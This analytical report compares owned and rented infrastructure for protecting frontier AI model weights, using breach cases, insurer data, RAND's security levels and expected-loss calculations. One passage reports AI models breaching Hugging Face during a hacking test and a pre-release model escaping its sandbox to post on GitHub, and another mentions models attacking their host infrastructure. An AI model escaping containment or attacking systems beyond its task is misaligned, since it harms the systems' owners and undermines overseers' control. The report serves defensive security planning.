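Criminals can steal data held in a cloud by logging in as the customer, without breaking into the provider's systems. In the spring of 2024 they did this to customers of Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other companies. They used real usernames and passwords that malware had copied from the computers of employees and contractors, in some cases years before. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated, found no evidence that anyone had broken into Snowflake itself. Mandiant and Snowflake notified about 165 organisations that might have had data stolen. The criminals took records of the calls and texts of nearly all AT&T's mobile customers, and a very large amount of customer data from Ticketmaster.

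The break-ins came to light after Mandiant obtained stolen records and traced them to a customer's Snowflake account. The breached accounts did not require a second proof of identity, so a password was enough. Customers are usually responsible for controlling access to their accounts, and any of these companies could have stopped the theft by requiring that second proof and changing old passwords. But Snowflake had left the second proof optional, and only later made it the default for new accounts. Because all its customers used the same kind of login, the thieves could use the same tools to try stolen passwords at one company after another, so exploiting the customers' separate mistakes took little effort.

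### Two losses without a thief

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, ran many of its systems in a private cloud operated by Google. In May 2024 Google accidentally deleted it. Google later explained that its staff had left a field blank in an internal tool when they set up the service, so the tool assigned the service a fixed one-year term and deleted it when the term ended. UniSuper received no warning because it had not requested the deletion.

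UniSuper had duplicated its systems across two locations, and the deletion removed both. It recovered using backups it kept with another provider, and Google said that backups in its own separate storage service had also survived and helped. Members still could not use their accounts for about a week. UniSuper could not have prevented the deletion, because it came from a tool UniSuper could not see.

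South Korea's government was less well prepared. On 26 September 2025 a lithium-ion battery caught fire at its data centre in Daejeon while workers were relocating the backup power supply. Operators shut down 647 government systems, a count that officials later raised to 709, and the fire destroyed 96 of them. One of the 96 was G-Drive, a shared file store that held about 858 terabytes of work by some 125,000 civil servants. G-Drive had no copy outside the building. Officials said it was too large for the backup arrangements. The ministry that manages the civil service had told its staff to keep their files only on G-Drive, and it lost years of them. Documents that had gone through formal approval survived in another system, and the government gradually restored other services from backups or rebuilt them.

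The Daejeon centre was on-premises for the state, which owned the building and the machines, but it worked like a provider for a ministry whose staff saved files there. The data was lost because every copy of G-Drive was in one building, and this would have happened under either arrangement. A developer would have trouble citing size as a reason not to keep copies elsewhere, because G-Drive's 858 terabytes could hold more than 400 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight.

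### What insurers' claims say

Cases become well known because they are dramatic, so they are a poor guide to how often each arrangement fails. Cyber insurers have better data because they know what software their customers use and which customers file claims.

At-Bay's *2024 InsurSec Rankings* (2024) draws on 55,000 policy-years (one policy in force for one year). At-Bay, a US insurer of mostly small and medium-sized firms, compared companies by email system, excluding those that had added a separate email filter. The rate of claims in which the attacker got in through email was 0.180% for firms running their own Exchange servers, 0.168% for those using Microsoft 365 and 0.053% for those using Google Workspace.

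The figures behind At-Bay's recommendation to move to hosted email show a gap of only about 7% between Microsoft's hosted service and a firm's own Exchange server. If the percentages are yearly rates, the average of 0.116% implies roughly 64 email claims in the entire sample, and chance could easily produce a 7% gap between two parts of it. The two hosted services differ far more. Dark Reading's *When It Comes to Email Security, the Cloud You Pick Matters* compares 2023 data from At-Bay and another insurer, Coalition, in which Microsoft 365 customers had about twice the claims of Google's customers. These numbers therefore only weakly support Albright's judgment that office software from a large provider is almost always safer, and a firm's choice of provider seems to matter more than its choice to use one.

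Even that ranking is unstable. At-Bay's *6 Key Findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report* reports that the claims rate of Google's customers had tripled a year later. That left it 29% below average, with Microsoft 365 at 13% above, so the gap had shrunk from threefold to about 1.6-fold. Most of these claims also have little to do with where the server is. Financial fraud made up 61% of At-Bay's email claims in 2023, and a fake invoice can fool an accountant wherever the mailbox is hosted.

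Self-run equipment looks much worse in the ransomware figures. At-Bay found in the same 2025 analysis that firms with a Cisco or Citrix VPN device on their premises were 6.8 times as likely to suffer a ransomware attack as firms with no detectable VPN, and firms with other on-premises VPNs were 3.7 times as likely. A VPN gateway would have shielded an Exchange server in 2021, but VPNs are now the most common way in for ransomware gangs. At-Bay's *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) reports that attackers got in through a VPN in 73% of ransomware claims where the entry point was known, up from 38% in 2023.

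These multiples overstate the danger of the device itself. A firm with no detectable VPN may have little on its premises for ransomware to encrypt, so the comparison is partly between firms with many servers of their own and firms with hardly any. That difference is unlikely to explain all of a nearly sevenfold gap, and evidence on one gang, Akira, supports a direct effect. In the second half of 2025, Akira targeted firms with SonicWall VPN devices. These devices were present in 86% of At-Bay's Akira cases for the year, and the insurer's ransomware claims more than doubled between the second quarter and the third.

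At-Bay sells monitoring and advertises it in the same pages of its 2026 report that say every firm that escaped encryption by Akira had round-the-clock monitoring, and that none of At-Bay's own monitoring customers filed an Akira claim. Google has republished on its own website the 2023 edition of the At-Bay ranking, which puts Google first. *It's Time to Say Goodbye to On-Premises Microsoft Exchange* (Andersen, 2025), written for Coalition, tells firms that exposed Exchange servers make an incident "significantly more likely" but gives no rate. Insurers do have a strong reason to assess risks accurately, because they lose money when they misjudge them. But the risks they cover are mainly fraud, ransomware and lawsuits. If a spy copies a company's trade secrets and the company never finds out, no claim is filed and the theft doesn't appear in the insurer's figures.

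### What studies of cloud adoption found

Researchers have compared breaches before and after organisations moved to the cloud. They have mostly studied US hospitals, which must disclose breaches of patient records. An industry database also tracks the hospitals' technology in detail.

Li, Kettinger and Yoo (2024), in *Dark Clouds on the Horizon*, found that hospitals that adopted cloud storage had more breaches by outsiders and more accidental breaches by their own staff in the short term. The effect on outside breaches faded over time until it was no longer statistically significant, and in the long term the hospitals had fewer accidental breaches than they would otherwise have had. Malicious breaches by insiders showed no significant link with cloud storage in either period. To reduce bias from hospitals choosing whether to adopt, the researchers matched adopters with similar hospitals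 and used the share of nearby hospitals with cloud storage as a stand-in for the pressure to adopt. They attribute the early rise to managers concentrating first on making the new system work and only later on securing it.

*Unraveling the Impact of Cloud Adoption on Cybersecurity Risks in Healthcare* (Menon, Jung and Ngac, 2024) also uses hospital technology data for 2011 to 2017, together with public breach records. Its preliminary result is that cloud adoption is associated with fewer breaches. The two studies may not conflict, because Menon and colleagues looked at cloud computing in general and Li and colleagues at storage, and an average over several years could hide an early rise in breaches followed by a fall. Neither study settles whether the cloud is safer for a technology company in 2026, because the cloud services hospitals bought a decade ago were different and the hospitals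 had small security teams.

A cruder comparison points the other way. CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, studied 5,409 companies and found that those with repeated data breaches used 31.6 cloud services on average, against 7.1 and 12.3 in its two other groups. CyberCube cautions that this does not show that cloud services cause breaches. Company size is the obvious alternative explanation, because big companies buy more services and also have more staff to trick and more data worth stealing. In At-Bay's 2026 figures, companies in the highest revenue band filed claims nearly seven times as often as those with revenue under $25 million. *Effects of Internal and External Factors on Hospital Data Breaches* cites a study of more than 6,000 health care facilities in which the number of beds and outpatient visits was associated with the likelihood of a breach, but it also cites another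 that found smaller hospitals more at risk.

Differences in detection also distort all these comparisons. An organisation with good logs finds more of its breaches, so it looks less safe than one that finds none. If the State Department had not bought the premium log, the 2023 intrusion might have gone on for months and been missing from breach statistics until much later.

### One at a time or all at once

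People who compare the two arrangements often say that self-run systems fail one at a time, through late patching, while a provider's failure affects many customers at once. At-Bay's 2026 report allows a rough test of this claim because it separates ransomware attacks on the insured firm from attacks on the firm's suppliers or customers that cause it a loss. In the table, 100 is the frequency of claims of all kinds in 2021.

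| Ransomware claims | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the insured firm | 16 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Attack on its supplier or customer | 2 | 11 | 16 | 2 |

Direct attacks rose steadily and then levelled off, while indirect attacks jumped and then fell sharply. At-Bay attributes the high years for indirect attacks to the mass exploitation of MOVEit, a file-transfer program, in 2023 and the attack on CDK Global, which supplies software to car dealers, in 2024. At-Bay's earlier announcement, *Remote Access Tools Behind 4 of 5 Ransomware Attacks in 2024* (2025), reported a 43% rise in supplier-driven claims for 2024, and a reader who saw only that year's figure might have expected the rise to continue.

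That fits the second half of the saying, but the first half needs correcting, because self-run systems share software and can fail together. Many companies ran MOVEit on their own machines, and attackers hit them together because they all had the same flaw. Self-run Exchange, SharePoint and SonicWall systems also failed in large groups within days or weeks. In the Exchange and SharePoint cases, prompt patching would not have protected the early victims.

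The two arrangements differ in how far one theft reaches and who can repair the damage. An attacker with a SharePoint exploit had to enter each server separately, and Eye Security found traces of compromise on about one in seventy. With a single key, Storm-0558 could open practically any mailbox that Microsoft hosted. Organizations that ran their own servers had some chance to disconnect a machine or watch it closely before attackers reached it. Exchange Online customers had no such option, and most had no log to check. But Microsoft disabled the key for everyone in one step, while thousands of server owners were slow to install a fix they already had.

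Attacks through their own equipment still cost ordinary firms more than attacks through suppliers and customers. Attackers got in through remote access in 24% of At-Bay's 2025 cyberattack claims, at an average cost of $433,000, and through suppliers and customers in 14%, at an average of $145,000. The remote access intrusions therefore cost about five times as much in total. But Akira's victims were mostly firms that happened to own a device it was exploiting, whereas a frontier developer has to worry about groups that target it specifically, as Storm-0558 targeted the officials handling US relations with China. Claims from small firms are weak evidence of how either arrangement performs against such a group.

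A developer that rents servers is exposed both to flaws that its own software shares with everyone else's and to failures in the provider's keys and internal tools.

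## How model weights differ from customer records

In the Exchange, SharePoint and Snowflake cases, attackers were after emails, documents and customer records. Those cases can guide an AI developer only as far as its weights resemble such data. Thieves reach both by much the same routes, but a theft of weights harms the owner more, and each additional place that holds a copy of them adds more risk.

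### Where the comparison holds

The US research organisation RAND (2024) lists 38 attack vectors for stealing weights, only five of which are specific to AI. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38, mostly against targets outside AI, and many of RAND's examples involve ordinary corporate carelessness.

A breach of LastPass, a password manager, began on an employee's home computer. The attackers exploited a flaw in a media program for which a fix had been available for more than two years. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through an access token that gave more access than its staff intended. That is as much data as 19 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight. A laptop stolen from an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs held personal data on 17.5 million people.

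A developer that neglects passwords, patches, settings or staff access can lose its weights in the same ways that companies lose customer records. The evidence about those failings therefore applies to weights too. As with customer records, most of these duties stay with the developer even when it rents machines from a cloud provider.

In some respects, weights are easier to guard than customer records. A card number has 16 digits, but a copy of frontier weights takes up about a terabyte, and RAND expects that size to make unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Fewer people also need access to the weights. A call-centre worker has to read a customer's record to help the customer, but most people who use a model need only its answers, so the developer can give them an interface that doesn't expose the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich,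 Steratore and colleagues, 2026), adds that a developer can gather its weights on a few secured servers but cannot do the same with its training methods, which are scattered across code, documents and people's memories.

The size of model weights makes them harder to steal, but it does not protect the key that decrypts them. A thief who already has an encrypted copy needs only that key, which is a few dozen bytes long. A key could leak through a side channel, meaning a signal such as a machine's power use, sound or radio emissions. Many of the experts RAND consulted thought such channels were too slow to leak a full set of weights.

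### What the owner cannot undo

A bank can cancel a stolen card in minutes, and Microsoft shut Storm-0558 out of Microsoft customers' mailboxes by cancelling one key. A developer can't disable stolen weights this way, because a copy runs without any contact with the company that trained it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Hosting sites can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but anyone who has saved a copy can keep using it and share it.

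Stolen weights differ most from stolen passwords and card numbers, which can be reissued. Weights are more like the most sensitive records, whose theft can't be undone. Nobody can reissue a medical history, and the State Department could not recall the 60,000 emails that Storm-0558 downloaded.

Customer records are also useful to a thief who steals only some of them, since each stolen card number works without the rest. A tenth of a weights file will probably not produce readable text, because the software has to do multiplications with every table in sequence. RAND treats the value of a partial copy as an open question. It cites researchers who used ordinary customer access to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the table that turns words into numbers, which did not give them a working model.

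Part of a model is of little use without the rest, so if a developer's staff interrupt a theft of weights halfway, they may have prevented nearly all of the loss. That is rarely true of a customer database. A company can, however, split its customer records among several sites so that no site holds them all. A developer can spread its weights over several servers in one building, but it cannot easily run one model across distant sites, so each site that serves users normally needs a full copy.

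That copy also has to be readable. A company can leave most customer records encrypted on disk and decrypt only the few that an employee opens, and it need not store passwords in readable form. But all of a model's weights ordinarily sit unencrypted in chip memory for as long as the service runs. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in chip memory, notes that developers serve models from rented chips, shared data centres and distant sites, and that the weights stay the same over millions of requests. An intruder who fails once can therefore try again for the same weights. As an example of the risk, RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let one program read what another had left in a graphics chip's memory. Confidential computing, a set of hardware features that shield data during processing, can reduce this exposure.

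### Who is harmed

A stolen customer database mainly harms the people listed in it. The theft of model weights harms the company that owns them, but it could also harm people who were never its customers, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with the stolen model. Bengio and colleagues warn that a thief could remove the safeguards from a highly capable model, and would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that restrain the developer.

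Using a stolen model costs far less than making one. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimate of less than half a cent to produce 1,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write. At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures are from 2024 and describe a long-outdated model, but a thief still avoids nearly all of the training cost. Unlike someone using a stolen card number, the thief needs suitable chips and has to know or work out the model's architecture, the arrangement of its tables.

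Part of the harm falls on outsiders, so a developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on security. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, calls for public investment in measures that individual companies "cannot justify commercially". Three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from the recommendations, as the paper discloses. Still, the economic reasoning is standard, and it applies to both owned and rented machines because a provider also bears only part of the harm.

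### Twenty sites

To see how much the need for full copies matters, suppose a company holds something worth V at 20 sites, and each site independently has a 0.5% chance per year of leaking everything it holds. The 0.5% is invented for illustration.

If the company splits customer records evenly among the sites, each leak costs V/20. The expected yearly loss is 20 × 0.5% × V/20, or 0.5% of V, so the number of sites doesn't affect it.

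If the company holds weights, each site has a full copy worth V. The first leak costs V, and later ones add little, since the secret is already out. The chance that no site leaks in a year is 0.995 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 90.5%. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.995^20 ≈ 9.5%,

so the expected loss is 9.5% of V, about 19 times as much as for the records. Both companies are equally likely to suffer a leak somewhere. The company with records loses a twentieth of its data, while the developer loses the model.

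| Sites | Expected yearly loss, records split evenly | Expected yearly loss, full copy of weights at each site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% of V | 0.5% of V |
| 5 | 0.5% of V | 2.5% of V |
| 20 | 0.5% of V | 9.5% of V |
| 100 | 0.5% of V | 39.4% of V |

The table shows a lower risk with fewer sites, whoever owns them. A developer that replaced 20 rented sites with five of its own would gain nothing if each of its own were four times as likely to leak, because five sites at 2% each give a 9.6% yearly chance of a leak. A single poorly secured site can also raise the total considerably. If 19 sites stay at 0.5% and the twentieth has a 5% chance, the total rises from 9.5% to 13.6%. RAND makes the same point without numbers, saying that a thief can take the weights from a less well-guarded extra copy even if security is otherwise comprehensive.

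### When the sites share software or staff

The calculation assumes that breaches at different sites are independent, which they seldom are. Twenty sites may run the same operating system, trust the same signing key and have the same six administrators. In 2021, attackers compromised thousands of Exchange servers because they all had the same flaws.

Let c be the yearly chance of a shared failure that opens every site, and s the chance that a given site leaks for a reason of its own. With n sites, the chance that the weights leak is

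1 − (1 − c) × (1 − s)^n.

Suppose first that each site's total risk stays at 0.5%, but 0.2 percentage points of it come from a cause shared by all the sites. The chance of losing the weights falls from 9.5% to about 6.0%, because some leaks that would have happened on separate occasions happen together. The expected loss for split records stays at 0.5% of V, but their owner's chance of losing everything at once rises from practically zero with independent sites to 0.2% per year.

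In practice, shared systems often add risks that separate sites do not have. If a common login system adds a 1% yearly chance of a failure at all sites at once, and each site keeps its own 0.5% chance, the figure for weights rises to 10.4% and the figure for records triples to 1.5% of V.

Shared systems are therefore less of a problem for weights than the usual advice on diversification implies. Spreading copies over several providers protects a developer against the kind of accident that hit UniSuper, in which one company's mistake deletes everything. But it also gives a thief several companies to try, and breaching any one of them is enough. A developer that uses a single provider, or only its own buildings, gives thieves fewer separate targets but depends more on one company's keys and administrators. Choosing between these approaches requires estimates of s and c, which depend on who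 is attacking.

### RAND's five attackers and five security levels

A fixed 0.5% fits burglars and opportunists better than it fits a foreign intelligence service, which can keep working on a target until it succeeds. RAND sorts attackers into five "operational capacities" by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level should withstand.

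| Level | Attacker it should stop | Size of one operation | Examples of what RAND's benchmark includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Access controls, multifactor login, a cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million | Staff reach the weights only through restricted software; two independent layers of security |
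| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on the rate of output; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for production use; eight layers |

Insiders don't fit neatly in the third row, because a disgruntled researcher doesn't have a team or a million dollars. RAND puts them there because they start with access and because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a crime syndicate.

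RAND estimates that the most capable nations can each run more than 100 SL4 operations a year but reserve operations at SL5, the highest level, for a handful of targets. A frontier developer should probably expect SL4 attacks. Whether it also faces SL5 attacks depends on how badly a government wants its model. RAND is also more cautious about defense at SL5. It writes that a system at SL1, SL3 or SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 security out of reach for the time being.

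To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They rated from one to five how likely a single operation of each size was to succeed with each of the 38 vectors against an average technology company. RAND then generally assigned each protective measure to the lowest level whose attacker could feasibly use the vector the measure blocks. Eight vectors were probably beyond the first three kinds of attacker but within reach of states, so a company that prepares only for criminals can overlook them.

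The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, so those levels are close to a consensus checklist. The upper levels are informed guesses, because the experts' views ranged from believing that SL3 measures would stop every attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

The lower security levels favour renting. RAND lists a cloud provider's data centre as the physical security for SL1, and remarks that organisations gain a variety of protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts general-purpose hardware at the most critical points, and expects that developers may have to change how data centres are set up. An ordinary server would not qualify, whether rented or in the developer's own building, so the developer would have to build a specialised setup or persuade a provider to build one.

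### How renting changes the exposure

RAND groups the 38 attack vectors into nine categories but does not sort them by who owns the machines. The sorting below is this report's own analysis, based on RAND's list, how providers and customers divide duties on rented servers, and the breaches of the past few years. It assumes that a young developer moves a site from its own building to a large provider and keeps the same number of copies of the weights.

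| RAND's category | Vectors | Exposure after moving to rented machines | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Barely changes | The developer still runs most of the software; a hypervisor adds some, and the provider patches it |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Higher | Thieves can also go after the provider's administrators and the developer's cloud account |
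| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Higher | The provider's signing keys may protect many customers at once |
| Bypassing the security system | 3 | Barely changes | Wrong settings and forgotten copies mostly come from the developer's own staff |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Barely changes | Most work through the model's public interface or its software, which are the same anywhere |
| Unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps and side channels | 3 | Higher | Other customers may share the machine, and the developer does not control the cabling |
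| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Lower | A large provider has more practice at guarding buildings |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Higher | The provider is a supplier with access, and it has suppliers of its own |
| Human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion and planted job candidates | 5 | Higher | The provider's staff become targets in addition to the developer's |

By this sorting, renting raises exposure in five categories (19 vectors in total), lowers it in one (seven vectors), and barely affects the other three (12 vectors in total). These counts don't settle which option is safer, because one vector may account for more of the danger than ten others, and "higher" may mean only slightly higher if the provider restricts its technicians well.

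Some rows also depend on the developer. The physical access row would reverse for a developer that builds its own site to military standards. The difference in the supply chain row would shrink for one that hires many contractors to build and maintain its site, because attackers could get in through any of them. A developer with its own data centre needs cooling contractors, and in one of RAND's examples, thieves reached the US retailer Target's payment data through the company that maintained its heating and air conditioning.

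RAND's experts gave similar answers about the digital categories, which are the first four in the table, but differed widely over unusual access, physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. Location makes a difference in six categories, including these four, so the people best placed to compare owned and rented machines disagree most about the threats that differ between them. RAND also warns that extra security in one category does not compensate for a gap in another. For example, a provider's strong fences don't protect against someone bribing a technician who works inside them.

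### The record of actual theft

RAND knows of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, whose weights leaked and could not be recovered. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, after the company had shared it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed a leak of one of its models, which its chief executive blamed on an employee of a customer with early access. Both developers had already given copies to other organisations, so neither leak required a break-in at a data centre, and where the developer kept its own copy made no difference.

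Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case of deliberate theft of model weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have become public since. Two incidents in 2026 came close enough to learn from.

In January a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's trial evidence covered about May 2022 to April 2023. According to SecureWorld's *Former Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Trade Secrets for China*, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents about the chips and systems on which Google trains its models. The documents were not model weights, but an employee stole them from the developer that relies least on other companies' machines.

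The second case was a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported the breach in July. The following week, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability and had relaxed their usual refusals for the test. ThreatDown's *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides* reports that the breach affected internal datasets and service credentials, and that one of the models was a pre-release version more capable than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A day before the announcement, OpenAI had described a separate incident in which a pre-release model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

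These incidents make RAND's scale harder to apply, because it measures attackers in people, months and dollars. If models can carry out part of an intrusion, a team of ten with $1 million may now achieve what once took a larger team, and a defence that met SL3 in 2024 may stop fewer attackers today. The incidents also add another attacker, the model itself, which starts inside the developer's systems, whether those are in its own facilities or a third-party cloud. Gekker and colleagues rank the study of such "AI self-attacks", in which a model attacks the infrastructure that hosts it, among the ten most cost-effective priorities in AI security.

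The lack of confirmed thefts is less reassuring if few thefts become public. Suppose that ten developers had weights worth stealing for five years each, and that each faced the 9.5% yearly risk from the 20-site example. If every theft became public, the chance of seeing none in those 50 developer-years would be less than 1%, so the true risk would almost certainly have been lower. But if only one theft in four became public, the chance of seeing none would be about 30%, so the lack of confirmed thefts would be consistent with a 9.5% risk.

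RAND gives reasons to think many thefts would stay hidden. It cites an earlier RAND study in which a typical secret software flaw went five years before an outsider found it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the public had never learned of the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about. A government that stole weights would also have good reason to run them in secret. The lack of publicly known thefts is therefore decent evidence against frequent theft by criminals, who would probably sell or publish what they took, but weak evidence against theft by spies.

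### Cheaper ways to get a similar model

One objection to this effort is that the weights are losing value, because a rival can use distillation, which means training its own model on a frontier model's answers. Distillation requires only customer accounts, so it works wherever the weights are held. In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six companies based in China had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

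Those who want a closed model's capabilities can wait for open-weight models to catch up. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests. Developers also replace their own models quickly, so a thief who needs months to put a stolen copy to use may end up with an outdated model. RAND notes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no point in guarding particular copies.

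This objection is serious, and RAND partly concedes it by listing distillation among its 38 attack vectors. The objection also weakens the argument about safeguards, because a company that distils a model chooses which safeguards to include, just as a thief would.

But distillation gives a rival less than theft does. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic said that distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the US frontier, but not level with it. This admission is more believable because Anthropic was asking for a crackdown on distillation at the time and had reason to stress how well it works. A distiller also needs chips for training and has to query the model through accounts that the developer can monitor and close. A thief with the weights can skip the training and query the model without limit and unobserved. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a stolen weight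 file as an "immediate, deployable capability" that takes no further research to use.

Attackers can also steal models that no customer can query. Outsiders cannot distil a model before its developer offers access, and there may be no open equivalent to download. The pre-release model in the Hugging Face incident was stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, and theft might have been an outsider's only way to get it.

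The expected loss is smaller if weights have a short useful life. If they lose their value evenly over the year it takes open models to catch up, the average loss from a theft at a random moment is half of V. In the 20-site example, this lowers the expected loss from 9.5% to about 4.8% of the original value, which is still more than nine times the figure for split records. Records also lose value with age.

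Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of the methods the developer used to make them. They consider certain methods more valuable than any single model, because a rival with enough chips and engineers can apply them to every later generation. This is a reason to guard the weights, but a secure building can't fully protect the methods, because employees also know them and take that knowledge with them when they leave work.

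A stolen model's danger to outsiders and its commercial value decline on different schedules. A model that can help someone plan a serious cyberattack can do so just as well after a better model comes out. Its theft matters until anyone can download something equally capable, or until defenders have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. The objection is strongest for a model that the developer already sells widely and that open models have nearly matched, and weakest for an unreleased model with dangerous abilities. A developer could reasonably run the widely sold model from many rented sites and keep the unreleased one in one or two places with much tighter security.

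## Keeping weights in the developer's own facility

A developer that wants to keep its unreleased model in one or two closely guarded places may build and run such a facility itself. It then has to do everything a cloud provider would otherwise do, from guarding the site to replacing broken fans, on top of its usual patching and access control.

Two recent drafts describe much of this work. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists requirements for a site that could withstand attacks by the strongest states. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), written for NIST, examines threats to the computers inside a data centre. It leaves the perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to separate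 work, though these make up most of an owner's duties.

### The developer's new duties

The building has to delay an intruder until guards arrive. Thiergart and colleagues adapt the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They call for unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio leakage, and entrances with two interlocking doors so that nobody can slip in behind an employee. Guards must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the protected material is locked away, or within five if it is not. A running data centre probably falls under the five-minute rule, because the weights are always loaded in memory. Perimeters usually fail through ordinary lapses, such as a propped door or a borrowed badge. The operator can detect these failures by checking whether the room holds more people than the door system admitted, or by hiring testers to try to get in.

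Staff and contractors need vetting before they start and at intervals afterwards. The SL5 draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels and calls for repeat checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected area without an escort, and they must always go in pairs. A private company cannot search government intelligence files, so it may hire someone who works for a foreign intelligence service. The draft describes such vetting as "inherently limited". Vetting can also miss an employee who is honest when checked but changes later. According to NIST guidance reproduced in the draft, disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with coworkers often precede some kinds of insider crime. Bulk downloads are another sign, though Google did not stop Linwei Ding from taking its chip documents.

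New hardware may arrive counterfeit or altered. The draft tells developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, such as by checking that they reject unsigned software, and to inspect critical parts with X-rays and electrical tests. An inspection might reveal a component that isn't in the maker's drawings. Sampling is a good way to find a bad batch, but it can easily miss a few machines that a spy has altered. If ten servers in a delivery of 10,000 contain an implant, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. To raise that chance to 95%, the developer would have to inspect about 2,600 servers.

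Firmware is the software built into the hardware, below the operating system. Guo and Tomlinson count attacks on it among the most significant threats to AI data centres, because malicious firmware survives reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. An infected server may seem to work perfectly. The signs are a firmware fingerprint that differs from the maker's, or an infection that returns after staff have wiped the machine. An attacker could rent a bare-metal server from a cloud provider, alter its firmware and hand it back for the next customer. A developer avoids that risk by owning servers that no one else has used.

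Hardware in these data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, so technicians will be in the building constantly. The SL5 draft requires a top-level employee to escort every outside technician and log what they do. The escort may not understand the repair well enough to notice a swapped part, but a serial number missing from the inventory would reveal the swap. A cooling company's remote access may also stay open after the job is done, and a login with no matching work order would reveal that.

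The developer also has to dispose of failed drives. A site with 10,000 drives, of which 1% fail each year, removes about two a week. Storage systems usually spread a large file over many drives, so one drive may hold only fragments of a checkpoint, but a thief could collect several. The standard precautions are to encrypt every drive from the first day and shred failed drives on site. The developer can detect a lapse by comparing the list of removed drives with the list of destroyed ones. A lapse may also come to light much later, when a drive appears for sale online.

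Someone also has to watch the site around the clock and know what to disconnect when something looks wrong. Frequent server failures make this harder, because a server that drops off the network may have failed or been physically opened. Where monitoring is poor, an outsider often discovers the breach first. Direct control of an environment does not make it secure, since OpenAI ran the environment in its containment incident of summer 2026.

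### Other companies in an owned building

A developer that owns its building still depends on companies that can reach the machines or switch them off.

| Company | What it can reach | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Walls, ducts and cabling before the developer moves in | A hidden device, or a gap in the shielding |
| Chip and server makers | Hardware design, firmware and later updates | A backdoor beneath everything the developer installs |
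| Maintenance firms | Cooling and power controls, sometimes remotely | A stolen login or a bribed technician |
| Landlord, if the developer leases the building or a cage | Corridors, shared power and network rooms | A hostile tenant next door |
| Power company and makers of electrical equipment | The electricity supply and spare parts | A shutdown, or a long wait for a replacement |

The chip maker is the hardest supplier to do without. Even Google, which designs its own AI chips, has other companies manufacture them. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone who can modify a chip during manufacturing could install a backdoor that bypasses every other protection. Developers also have to ask for security features while the chip is still being designed.

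The choice of landlord matters when a developer puts its own machines in a colocation facility, because other tenants share the building. Feldman (2026) points out in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that American and Chinese companies lease space under the same roof, where a spy could plant a device near a rival's servers or alter the hardware. A locked cage protects better against altered hardware than against a device planted nearby.

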